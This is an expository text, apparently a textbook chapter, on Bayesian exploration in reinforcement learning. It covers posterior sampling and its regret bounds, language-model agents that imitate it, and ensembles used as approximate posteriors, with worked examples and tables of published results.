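*Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) replaced each estimate with a distribution. It treats the total future reward from a state-action pair as normally distributed, with an unknown mean and precision, and keeps a conjugate posterior for both. The learner observes only a single reward, not the total that follows, so it has to estimate the rest from its current beliefs about the next state. The method also treats the values of different state-action pairs as independent, which Dearden and colleagues acknowledge is probably false because the Bellman equation relates them. In the courier's case, treating the fast-riding rate on the second delivery as independent of the rate on the first would lower the standard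 deviation from 0.21 to 0.18.

They compared two ways of choosing an action. One, Thompson sampling applied to the action values in the current state, depends on the probability that an action is best but not on how much better it might be. Suppose one action is certainly worth 10 and another is equally likely to be worth 5 or 13. Thompson sampling tries the second action half the time, and would do the same if its possible values were 7 and 11. The other method adds the expected gain from learning an action's true value to that action's expected value. The second action then scores $9+1.5=10.5$ when its possible values are 5 and 13, which is enough to be chosen over the action worth 10, but only $9+0.5=9.5$ when they are 7 and 11. This method performed best in all of their experiments.

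In *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling*, Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati (2025) return to the simpler rule of drawing a value for each action and taking the highest. They show that with a learning rate of $1/n$ on the $n$th visit, the Q-learning update is exactly Bayes' rule for a normal belief, provided that the target $r+\hat V(s')$ is an unbiased observation. In practice the target is biased, because $\hat V(s')$ comes from the learner's own estimates, which are poor at first. To correct for this, they add uncertainty to the posterior, which leads to a learning rate of $(H+1)/(H+n)$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. In a ten-step problem, the eleventh visit then gets a weight of 0.52, compared with 0.09 under the $1/n$ rate, so the early targets lose influence quickly.

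For $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and $T$ steps in total, Agrawal and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can guarantee regret below order $H\sqrt{SAT}$. The proof uses a very wide posterior. When episodes last ten steps, the value of an untried action has a posterior standard deviation of about 253, though the true value must lie between 0 and 10.

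Beliefs about values take little memory and need no planning. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 values to store, compared with 40,000 transition probabilities. But a posterior over environments uses each observation more fully. If the courier discovers that hills are more tiring than expected, replanning immediately changes the value of every route that leads to a hill, whereas Q-learning changes those values only as the courier rides the routes again. Dearden, Friedman and Andre, in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, combined the two approaches by keeping a posterior over the environment and deriving distributions over state-action values from it.

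### One environment per episode

Strens (2000), in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a simpler way to act on a posterior over environments, now known as posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, or PSRL. It is easiest to describe for problems that come in episodes, runs of a fixed number of steps after which the situation starts afresh. In each episode, the decision maker does the following:

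1. Draw one complete environment from the posterior, with a mean reward and a set of transition probabilities for every state-action pair.
2. Solve it with the Bellman equation, working backwards from the last step.
3. Follow the resulting policy until the episode ends.
4. Add the observed rewards and transitions to the counts.

Suppose the courier draws on-time rates of 0.8 for fast riding, 0.5 for slow riding and 0.2 when tired, and a 90% chance of staying fresh after a slow ride. If the drawn chance of staying fresh after a fast ride is 60%, starting fast is worth 1.36 and starting slowly 1.24, so the courier starts fast. If that chance is 30%, starting fast is worth 1.18, so the courier starts slowly.

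Russo and colleagues point out that this is Thompson sampling with whole policies as the arms and episodes as the rounds. The posterior over environments connects the policies, so one episode can change beliefs about many of them. Treating them as unrelated arms would be infeasible, since even 6 states, 2 actions and 20 steps allow $2^{120}$ policies.

Strens kept each draw for a whole episode partly to save computation, but mainly to make exploration consistent. Testing a hypothesis often requires choosing several actions in a row as if it were true.

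### Ten steps to a reward

In a simple example, a learner walks a corridor ten steps long in episodes of ten moves. Each step forward gives a reward of −0.01 and each step back gives 0. The far end holds either a reward of 1 or nothing, with equal probability, and the learner knows everything else about the corridor. It reaches the end only if all ten moves are forward, so moving at random gets it there once in $2^{10}=1{,}024$ episodes on average.

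When the learner draws one environment per episode, that environment contains a prize half the time. The best policy in it is then to walk forward ten times, which reveals whether the prize exists. The learner therefore takes two episodes on average to reach the end.

Now suppose the learner makes a new draw before every move. Its first step is forward with probability one half. That step reveals nothing about the prize, so the next draw is again equally likely to include one or not. If a draw has no prize, the learner steps back to save the 0.01 and then has too few moves left to reach the end. It therefore needs ten favourable draws in a row, which happens on average once in 1,024 episodes, no more often than if it moved at random.

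The difference is larger if the prize is unlikely:

| Method | Average episodes to reach the end if the prior chance of a prize is 50% | If it is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| New draw before every move | 1,024 | About 10 trillion |
| One draw per episode | 2 | 20 |
| Highest expected reward | 1 | Never |

The last row shows a greedy decision maker, who compares the expected prize with the 0.10 penalty for walking. If the chance of a prize is 50%, the decision maker walks at once. If it is 5%, walking loses 0.05 on average, so the decision maker never finds out whether the prize is there, however many episodes remain to collect it.

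Russo and colleagues use a similar chain in which the learner starts in the middle and exactly one of the two ends gives a reward. Every draw favours one end, so a learner that keeps its draw for the whole episode finds out in the first episode which end has the reward. They also simulated learners that started with vague priors over every reward and transition. Drawing at every step was not as bad there, but it still did worse than drawing once per episode, and the gap grew as the chain got longer.

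Keeping a draw can also waste steps. If a sign halfway down the corridor showed that the end was empty, a learner committed to the original policy would still walk the last five steps. Problems without natural episodes need some other rule for when to draw again. Strens suggests a fixed interval, based on how many steps ahead the learner needs to plan. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, also tried drawing again whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair had doubled.

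### The regret bound

Osband and colleagues proved the first bound on the regret of PSRL. Over $T$ steps in episodes of length $\tau$, its Bayesian regret is at most of order

$$\tau S\sqrt{AT\log(SAT)}.$$

The theorem assumes that the true environment comes from the prior, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the learner knows the finite sets of states and actions and the episode length. The learner must also sample environments from the exact posterior and solve each one exactly. The prior can have any form.

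As in a bandit, the truth and the draw have the same distribution given the data so far. The best achievable value therefore has the same expectation in the true environment $M^*$ as in the environment $M_k$ drawn for episode $k$. Write $V_M^\pi$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, $\pi^*$ for the best policy in the true environment and $\pi_k$ for the policy that the learner follows. Then

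$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_{M^*}^{\pi^*}-V_{M^*}^{\pi_k}\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[V_{M_k}^{\pi_k}-V_{M^*}^{\pi_k}\big].$$

The left side is the regret, which involves the unknown best policy. The right side involves only the policy that the learner follows. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) describes this simplification as crucial. The right side is the policy's value in the drawn environment minus its value in the true one. The Bellman equation breaks this difference into one-step errors at the states the learner visits. If those errors are large, the episode also supplies data at the states where the drawn environment was wrong.

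Osband and colleagues tested PSRL on RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which swimming left with the current always works and swimming right against it often fails. The left end gives a small reward and the right end a much larger one. Over 10,000 steps in episodes of 20, PSRL had an average regret of 69. UCRL2, which assumes the most favourable environment that is still plausible, had a regret of 1,260. The theorem's bound, even without its constant and logarithm, is about 17,000, which is more than the 10,000 that any learner could lose. The bound therefore describes how regret grows in long runs but is little help in estimating its size in this experiment.

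UCRL2 does badly partly because it allows for a favourable error in every state-action pair at once. Suppose the values of ten steps are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so a bound two standard deviations above the mean of the sum is about 6.3 above it. Adding two standard deviations to each step separately puts the bound 20 above the mean. A draw from the posterior rarely has all ten errors in the same direction.

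*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) lowered the bound for PSRL to order $H\sqrt{SAT}$, where $H$ is the episode length, again ignoring logarithms. For RiverSwim, this reduces the figure from 17,000 to about 6,900. But the proof requires an independent Dirichlet prior for each state-action pair, which excludes many reasonable beliefs, such as the belief that a courier who tires quickly on fast rides is also likely to recover slowly.

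Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, removed that restriction. They let the rewards and transition probabilities differ from one step of the episode to the next, and they allow any prior, including one that links all of these quantities. Over $K$ episodes, they prove that the Bayesian regret of unmodified PSRL is at most of order

$$\sqrt{SAH^3K}+S^2AH^2,$$

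apart from logarithms. The first term matches the best rate that any method can guarantee. The second is a fixed cost, but for a problem the size of RiverSwim it comes to 28,800, which is the most a learner could earn in 1,440 episodes. The guarantee is therefore about long runs too.

The hard part of the proof is that the drawn transition probabilities $P_k$ and the values $V_k$ computed from them depend on each other. Goo and Hong place the observed transition frequencies $\hat p$ between the drawn and the true probabilities:

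$$(P_k-P^*)V_k=(P_k-\hat p)V_k+(\hat p-P^*)V^*+(\hat p-P^*)(V_k-V^*).$$

Each of the first two terms pairs an environment's transition probabilities with its own values, which allows a tight bound. The third term contains the difference between the drawn and true values and needs a looser bound, which adds a factor of $\sqrt S$. This factor affects only the fixed part of the overall bound.

### Problems too large for a table

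None of this helps directly when the states are camera images or conversations, because the same state rarely occurs twice, so there are no repeat visits to count. One solution is to assume structure. If the rewards are known and the transition probabilities are a weighted combination of $d$ known models with unknown weights, Goo and Hong's bound becomes $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, which does not depend on the number of states. With neural networks, most researchers have instead approximated a posterior over state-action values, for example with the ensemble in a bootstrapped deep Q-network.

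*Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) implements PSRL with three language models. The first reads a written summary of what is known and unknown about the environment and writes one plausible hypothesis about it. The second chooses actions as if that hypothesis were true. After the episode, the third revises the summary based on what happened. In the word game Wordle, the hypothesis is a possible target word. The summary stands in for a posterior, but the revisions aren't guaranteed to follow Bayes' rule.

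The first test was a bandit with five arms, one with a success rate of 0.6 and four with 0.4. The agent's behaviour depended heavily on the sampling model's temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is. At a temperature of 1 or below, the hypotheses mostly favoured the arm with the most successes so far, so the agent was close to greedy. At 1.2 it had lower regret over 100 rounds than ordinary Thompson sampling, though in only 20 runs. This dependence on temperature is a weakness, because in real Thompson sampling the posterior alone determines how much the draws vary.

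The method did better on two tasks that ordinary PSRL cannot handle in their natural-language form: a lock with 720 possible codes and eight attempts, and Wordle with six attempts. In both, the agent had lower regret than three other designs for language-model agents. In Wordle, the agent used GPT-4o, and the best rival had no statistically significant advantage over it even when the rival used the stronger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

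A customer-service task showed how much the prior matters. GPT-4o listed possible causes of a customer's problem and gave each a probability, but the list sometimes left out the true cause. When Arumugam and Griffiths made sure the true cause was listed, while still letting GPT-4o choose its probability, the agent did far better than its rivals. Without that help, it was not clearly worse than them.

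On a three-state version of RiverSwim, regret with GPT-4o grew almost in proportion to the number of episodes. With o1-mini, a reasoning model, the agent matched ordinary PSRL, but it failed with four states and episodes of 20 steps instead of 6. The hypotheses still gave some probability to transitions that never happen, and the model that chose the actions often planned badly even when the hypothesis was accurate. GPT-4o and o1-mini both date from 2024, so newer models may handle versions with more states. Still, ordinary PSRL solves the six-state version with a small table of counts, so a language model is worth using mainly where no such table is possible.

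*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) presents the three-model design as a reusable template and describes the written posterior as giving up statistical rigour for tractability. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots. The method samples a written instruction that determines how the robot behaves during an attempt. A vision-language model then uses the results to revise the distribution over instructions. Choosing an instruction corresponds to choosing a policy in PSRL, but the method has no explicit posterior over environments.

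Even a perfect imitation of PSRL would inherit Thompson sampling's weakness of never choosing an action that is informative but cannot be optimal. In Wordle, the agent always guesses a word that could be the answer. Once it knows three of the five letters, each guess tests only two new ones, although a guess known to be wrong could test five. Arumugam and Griffiths also built a version that weighs expected regret against information, using language models to estimate both. On the lock, this version tested unknown digits sooner than their PSRL agent and had lower regret. On a bandit with ten ordinary arms and one revealing arm, it pulled the revealing arm first and the best arm from then on, while the PSRL agent never learned to do so.

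## Ensembles as substitutes for a posterior

Beta and Dirichlet posteriors are easy to maintain because each new observation only adds one to a count. Most models have no such shortcut. Bayes' rule divides by a sum over every candidate model, and for a neural network every setting of the weights is a separate candidate. Even a model with 20 weights that can each take ten values has $10^{20}$ settings. Real networks have millions of continuous weights, so the sum becomes an integral over millions of dimensions, which nobody can compute exactly.

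The usual approximations have their own problems. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the best weights. Lu and Van Roy (2017), in *Ensemble Sampling*, object that it suits only posteriors with a single peak and its computing time grows with the square of the number of weights. For a small language model with 14.5 million weights, the full covariance matrix would take up about 420 terabytes. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves at random among models and visits each in proportion to its posterior probability, is very slow for large networks. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. According to a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, the common versions fit only one peak of a posterior that has many, so they understate the uncertainty.

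An ensemble avoids computing the integral. We train several ordinary models so that they differ where the data leave the answer uncertain. The models can differ in structure, such as which variables cause which, but the methods below keep one structure and vary its parameters.

### Refitting on resampled data

The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, makes members differ by giving each one different data:

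1. From $N$ data points, draw $N$ at random, putting each one back after drawing it.
2. Fit a model to this sample.
3. Repeat for every member.

A given point is missing from a sample with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, or about 0.37 for large $N$, so each member trains on about 63% of the distinct points.

For the arm that paid off twice in five pulls, the resampled success rates have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.22. A smoother version, the weighted bootstrap, gives the data points random weights from a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to 1. The weighted success rate has exactly a Beta(2,3) distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The posterior under a uniform prior was Beta(3,4), so the weighted bootstrap behaves like a posterior whose prior adds no pseudo-counts.

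This matters little when there is plenty of data, but it can lead to serious mistakes when data are scarce. If an arm failed on its only two pulls, its success rate is 0 in every resample, so every ensemble member predicts that it will never succeed. A decision maker who trusts the ensemble will not try that arm again. Under a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(1,3), which still has a mean of 0.25.

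### Ten heads on one network

*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) brought the bootstrap to deep reinforcement learning. A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates state-action values with a neural network. The bootstrapped version has a shared body and ten output branches, or heads, each with its own value estimates. At the start of each episode, the learner picks one head at random, and until the episode ends it takes the actions that head values most highly. This imitates posterior sampling, which draws one environment per episode, but avoids having to solve the drawn environment.

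"Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN" tests its method on chains of $N$ states. A learner that explores without planning several steps ahead needs at least $99+2^{N-11}$ episodes on average to learn such a chain. At 22 states that is 2,147 episodes, more than the 2,000 allowed in the experiment. Only the bootstrapped network handled long chains, outperforming a version that picked a new head at every step and another that combined the heads into one policy. On 49 Atari games it reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than an ordinary deep Q-network, though its peak performance was similar.

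The Atari version did not use the bootstrap. Osband and colleagues had found that varying the share of data each head received made little difference, a result they called strange. They then trained every head on all the data to save computation. The heads still differed because they started from different random weights and each learned from targets based on its own earlier estimates. Osband and colleagues warned that random starting weights would not provide enough variety in every problem.

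### Retraining from different seeds

Deep ensembles do without resampling altogether. The recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*:

1. Build a network that outputs a probability for each class or, if the target is a quantity, a mean and a variance.
2. Train it with a proper scoring rule, a score that is best on average when the forecast equals the true probabilities.
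3. Train several copies on all the data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The default is five.
4. Average the predicted distributions with equal weights.

An optional extra step adds training examples altered slightly to make them harder. In the experiments, resampling the data made the results worse. Neural networks usually benefit from more data, and a resample leaves out over a third of the distinct examples.

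Retraining produces different networks because the training loss has many minima, and the random start helps determine which one a network reaches. A linear regression has a single best fit, so every seed leads to the same model. A thousand such models would agree even if they were trained on only three data points. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues therefore recommend resampling the data for models whose training is deterministic.

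### Adding noise to the prior and the data

Neither the bootstrap nor a deep ensemble contains an explicit prior. Lu and Van Roy's ensemble sampling adds one, and was inspired by the bootstrapped Q-network:

1. Draw a separate starting model from the prior for each member.
2. In each round, pick a member uniformly at random and take the action that is best under it.
3. Give every member its own copy of the observed reward, with random noise added.
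4. Refit each member to its noisy rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its own starting model.

If the model predicts a reward $f_\theta(a)$ for action $a$, member $m$ minimises

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_t\big(r_t+w_{t,m}-f_\theta(a_t)\big)^2+(\theta-\theta_{0,m})^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(\theta-\theta_{0,m}).$$

Here $\theta_{0,m}$ is the member's draw from the prior, $\Sigma_0$ is the prior covariance, and $w_{t,m}$ is Gaussian noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ as the reward noise.

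The commuter in the earlier example expected a new route to take 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10, and single trips varied with a standard deviation of 5. The first trip took 20 minutes. One ensemble member might start from 38 and be fitted to a noisy trip time of 17 minutes, which gives a fitted mean of 21.2. Another might start from 24 and be fitted to 26 minutes, which gives 25.6. Over many members, the fitted means average 22 and have a standard deviation of 4.5, as in the posterior. Without the noise added to the trip time, the standard deviation would be only 2. If all the members started from 30, their estimates would be identical before the first trip.

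Lu and Van Roy prove that this match is exact for linear models with normal noise if the actions are fixed in advance. When the ensemble members are neural networks, each reduces the same expression by gradient descent, but the match is not guaranteed to be exact.

### Splitting the entropy

To read uncertainty off an ensemble, we need a measure of disagreement. Suppose that member $m$ of an ensemble of $M$ gives a yes-or-no outcome probability $p_m$, and that $\bar p$ is the average. The entropy of a probability is $H(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, in bits. Then

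$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\Big(H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)\Big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The epistemic term is the mutual information between the outcome and a randomly chosen member.

| Members' predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
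| 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.019 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |

If three ensemble members predict probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the entropies of their predictions are 0.469, 1 and 0.469 bits, which average 0.646. Their average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The remaining 0.354 bits come from disagreement between the members and are the epistemic part of the total. If all three members predicted 0.5, the total would still be 1 bit but none of it would be epistemic, even if the members all shared an error.

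Gillis and Trappenberg describe the criticism that members with vague but distinct predictions get a very low epistemic score, as the third row illustrates. Some researchers prefer to average a divergence over all pairs of members, but the most common divergence becomes infinite if an outcome has zero probability under one member and not under another. Small ensembles also limit the entropy measure. With three members, it cannot exceed $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits of epistemic uncertainty, although uncertainty among 1,000 classes can approach 10 bits.

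### What the disagreement measures

Jain and Bates compared this score with its Bayesian counterpart, the mutual information between the outcome and the model's parameters under the exact posterior. They proved in October 2025 that the bootstrap estimate divided by the Bayesian value tends to 1 as the data grow. For a yes-or-no outcome with true probability $p$, both are approximately

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)}{2p(1-p)},$$

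where $\hat p$ is the fitted prediction and the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For a coin tossed $n$ times, the variance is $p(1-p)/n$, so the epistemic uncertainty is about $1/(2n)$ whatever the coin's bias. It falls from 0.005 after 100 tosses to 0.0005 after 1,000.

A deep ensemble captures only the disagreement that comes from randomness in training. To see how much it misses, Jain and Bates made many randomly reweighted copies of each training set and trained a deep ensemble on each copy. Disagreement within one of these ensembles comes from the random seeds, and disagreement between their average predictions comes from the data. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this took 25 ensembles of 25 networks. They also trained an ordinary deep ensemble on the original data. The last two columns below give slopes of lines fitted across the test examples:

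| Task | Training examples | Data part ÷ seed part | Deep ensemble ÷ seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| News topics | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

Training randomness was the larger part in every task, and the ordinary deep ensemble captured most of it. It also ranked the test examples in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. The deep ensemble captured roughly 88% of the whole bootstrap estimate for CIFAR-10 but only about 51% for skin lesions, the task with the fewest training examples. These percentages are rough estimates, calculated by dividing the last column by one plus the column before it.

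The theorem's proof assumes that the model has the right form and that the data determine a single best set of parameters. Perfect training would then produce the same model from every seed, so the members of a deep ensemble would not disagree. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for neural networks. The theorem therefore supports the bootstrap for models that meet these assumptions, but the evidence for deep ensembles comes from the experiments.

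They also suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce the uncertainty in a prediction more than additional data would. Adding members averages out the effects of individual seeds, although it doesn't make the members agree more. If the suggestion is right, computing time can reduce much of what the score classifies as epistemic, which fits the earlier argument that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource.

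### Members that barely disagree

Image and text classifiers may be favourable cases for ensembles. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested deep ensembles of graph neural networks on eight datasets of networks and molecules. A graph neural network makes predictions about each node, or about the whole graph, by repeatedly mixing information from neighbouring nodes.

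On one dataset, Vieira and colleagues compared models that predicted missing traffic speeds on a road network. They scored the predictions by negative log-likelihood, which penalises low probability on the true value (lower is better). The ensemble of five networks scored 2.39 and a single network 2.51. Both were badly overconfident, since a prediction that ignored location scored 1.37. A Bayesian version of the same kind of network scored 1.32, and a Gaussian process, which models how strongly speeds at connected places vary together, scored 0.98.

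The other datasets were less extreme, but the gains from ensembling were still small. In earlier image studies, an ensemble typically assigned about 20% more likelihood to the correct answers than a single network. On graphs, the gain was below 1% for classification. For predicting quantities, it was typically about 5% and at most about 14%. When the test data came from a different distribution than the training data, errors grew but the gain stayed below 3%. Ensembles of ten showed nearly the same pattern as ensembles of five.

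Even these gains came mostly from better point predictions. Vieira and colleagues combined the ensemble's average prediction with the variance from one randomly chosen member, and on two of the three regression datasets this did almost as well as the full ensemble. The members computed nearly the same function with different weights. Averaging their weights generally produced a worse network, which would not happen if they had converged to the same ones.

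The explanation for node-level tasks starts from the mixing of neighbours, which makes predictions vary smoothly across the graph. Every member fits the labelled nodes, so the members agree there. If their predictions can change only a little from one node to the next, they have little room to diverge in between. For members that fit the labels exactly, Vieira and colleagues prove that the variance between members, summed over all nodes, is at most

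$$\frac{\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\rho$ limits the average roughness of the predictions, measured by squared differences between neighbours, and $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the least roughness that can fit the labels. The number $\lambda$ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones. The bound doesn't explain why the Bayesian network did better on the road data, but that result shows that this kind of network can express more useful uncertainty than retraining produced.

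Disagreement between seeds therefore depends on both the architecture and the data. Gillis and Trappenberg report a similar problem with BatchEnsemble, a less resource-intensive method whose members share most of their weights and end up nearly identical. Anyone who treats agreement as confidence should first check that the members disagree on examples known to be unfamiliar.

### How many members are enough?

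The clearest results on ensemble size concern linear bandits, where an action's mean reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features with unknown weights. Lu and Van Roy's theorem appeared to need a number of members that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds $T$. For $K$ actions and an extra loss of at most $\varepsilon\Delta$ per round, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and worst actions, the condition was

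$$M\ge\frac{4K}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{4KT}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

With ten actions, 1,000 rounds and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about 70,000 members, while Thompson sampling would need only 1,000 draws. A fixed loss per round also adds up to regret proportional to $T$. For regret to grow only like $\sqrt T$, $\varepsilon$ has to shrink as $T$ grows, so the ensemble has to grow at least in proportion to $T$.

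The proof was also wrong. *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) identified the error, and *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) reports that Lu and Van Roy confirmed it in an updated manuscript. The 2022 paper gave a correct bound on Bayesian regret, equal to Thompson sampling's bound plus a term for the mismatch between the ensemble and the posterior. But the ensemble still had to grow in proportion to $T$ to keep that term small.

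The difficulty is that ensemble members keep their noise from round to round, whereas Thompson sampling makes a fresh draw each round that is independent of everything else given the data so far. Suppose random noise has raised a member's estimate of an action's reward. The decision maker then favours that action whenever it picks that member, which adds more results from the action to the data used to refit every member. The noise therefore influences which data are collected, and those data determine how much the noise matters later. As a result, an analyst can no longer treat the members as independent draws from the posterior.

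*Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* gave the first guarantee for an ensemble of order $d\log T$, but with regret about $d$ times worse than the bound for Thompson sampling. Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling*, removed that extra factor. Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, reduced the size further in September 2026. Their table of results includes those below. The third column evaluates each expression for 20 features and a million rounds, leaving out constants:

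| Source | Order of ensemble size | Example | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* | $dT$ | 20,000,000 | $\sqrt{dT}$, averaged over the prior |
| *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* | $d\log T$ | 276 | $d^{5/2}\sqrt T$ |
| Janz and colleagues | $d\log T$ | 276 | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ |
| Hwang and Oh | $d\log d+d\log\log T$ | 112 | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ |

The bound for Thompson sampling is also of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ when there may be infinitely many actions. With $K$ actions, it can be as low as $d\sqrt{T\log K}$, which Hwang and Oh's method also matches.

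The method discards the members' accumulated noise and draws it afresh whenever the information about some combination of features has doubled since the last refresh. With 20 features and the paper's settings, this happens fewer than 200 times in a million rounds. The data change only moderately between refreshes, so the effect of the noise is easier to control. The number of refreshes grows like $d\log T$, and the required ensemble size depends on the logarithm of that number, which is where $\log\log T$ comes from.

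Janz and colleagues also prove that an ensemble with $d/2$ members or fewer has regret that grows in proportion to $T$ on some problems. Suppose an action can be any 20-dimensional vector of length at most 1, and the ensemble has ten members. Each member's best action points in the direction of its own estimate. All later actions and refitted estimates are combinations of the ten starting estimates, so the ensemble never explores the other ten dimensions. If the true weights have length 1 and lie equally in the explored and unexplored dimensions, the best action the ensemble can find earns 0.71 per round instead of 1, however long it runs.

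These results describe how the ensemble size should grow, but the example figures are not recommended sizes. Janz and colleagues' theorem requires at least $2{,}000\,d\ln(T/\delta)$ members, where $\delta$ controls the probability that the guarantee fails. For the example above with $\delta=0.05$, that is about 670,000 members. In Hwang and Oh's experiments, much smaller ensembles had regret comparable to other randomised methods, including Thompson sampling. None of these results cover neural networks, for which ensembles of five are common because each member requires a full training run.

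### Testing an ensemble

Nobody can check an ensemble of large networks against the exact posterior, so researchers test its predictions. One test is calibration, which requires about 95% of a method's 95% intervals to contain the true value. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for calibration and for recognising unfamiliar inputs. They caution that the ensembles' advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated, and that many comparisons allow the ensemble several times as much training as its rivals.

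A comparison from NVIDIA shows how much the ranking of uncertainty methods depends on the test. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the air pressure and friction on a car's surface, which otherwise takes a slow simulation. They compared an ensemble of five networks with a Gaussian-process method and with dropout, which ran one network 20 times with random parts switched off. All the training cars were fastbacks, but the tests also included notchbacks and estates.

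| Test | Ensemble | Gaussian process | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals, fastbacks | 68% | 90% | 51% |
| The same after rescaling | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| After rescaling, estates | 95% | 91% | 93% |
| Rank correlation of uncertainty with error, fastbacks | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Telling estates from fastbacks (0.5 is chance) | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The ensemble's original intervals were far too narrow, so Tangsali and colleagues multiplied its standard deviations by about 3, a factor based on errors on 100 held-out fastbacks. After that correction, its intervals remained the most reliable on the unfamiliar cars. The Gaussian process had the advantage of an extra output trained to predict the size of the remaining errors, which supplied most of its stated uncertainty. The ensemble was best at recognising estates, but no method could reliably tell notchbacks from fastbacks.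 A standard deviation estimated from five members is also noisy, typically off by about 35% even under ideal conditions.

Checking calibration on single outcomes does not test joint predictions. A car's drag, for example, is the sum of forces over its whole surface. If the errors at 100 equal patches all move together, the total is ten times as uncertain as it would be with independent errors. Tangsali and colleagues computed drag separately from each ensemble member's complete prediction, which preserves the correlations between errors at different points. The resulting standard deviation was 15 to 22 times what they got by treating every point as independent. For dropout, the factor was only about 1.1. However, drag predictions with larger predicted uncertainty did not consistently have larger errors.

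The most direct test is to let the ensemble guide a decision and measure the loss, which in a bandit is the regret. For the cars, Tangsali and colleagues considered an engineer who can check only some designs with the full simulation and picks those with the most uncertain pressure predictions. They scored each method by how far its ordering fell short of one based on the true errors, so 0 is perfect. The Gaussian process did better on fastbacks, scoring 0.013 to the ensemble's 0.030, but worse on estates, scoring 0.037 to the ensemble's 0.023. Several of the differences between methods were within the margin of error, and choosing designs by uncertainty helped only modestly with every method.

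## Ensembles of causal models

The ensembles described so far kept one structure and varied its parameters. An ensemble of causal models also includes models with different causal graphs. Two graphs can fit the same records equally well but lead to opposite recommendations, as in the example of the drug and blood pressure.

*Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (Kaptein, 2025) gives the example of a government agency deciding whether to expand a job-training programme. The agency's records show that people who took the training are more likely to have a job. Training may make people more employable, or people with better job prospects may be more likely to train, because they are more motivated or because employers encourage promising workers to do it.

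Suppose 60% of the people who trained have a job, compared with 50% of the others. Those figures are enough to predict who has a job, but a decision about expansion needs the effect of setting the treatment:

$$P(\text{job}\mid do(\text{training}))-P(\text{job}\mid do(\text{no training})).$$

If training causes employment and nothing else influences both, this is 0.10. If employment prospects cause training, it is 0, and the extra places would waste money.

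Instead of committing to one graph, the agency can average over all of them. Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning*, write the average, in slightly different notation, as

$$p(y\mid do(x),D)=\sum_G P(G\mid D)\int p(y\mid do(x),\theta,G)\,p(\theta\mid G,D)\,d\theta.$$

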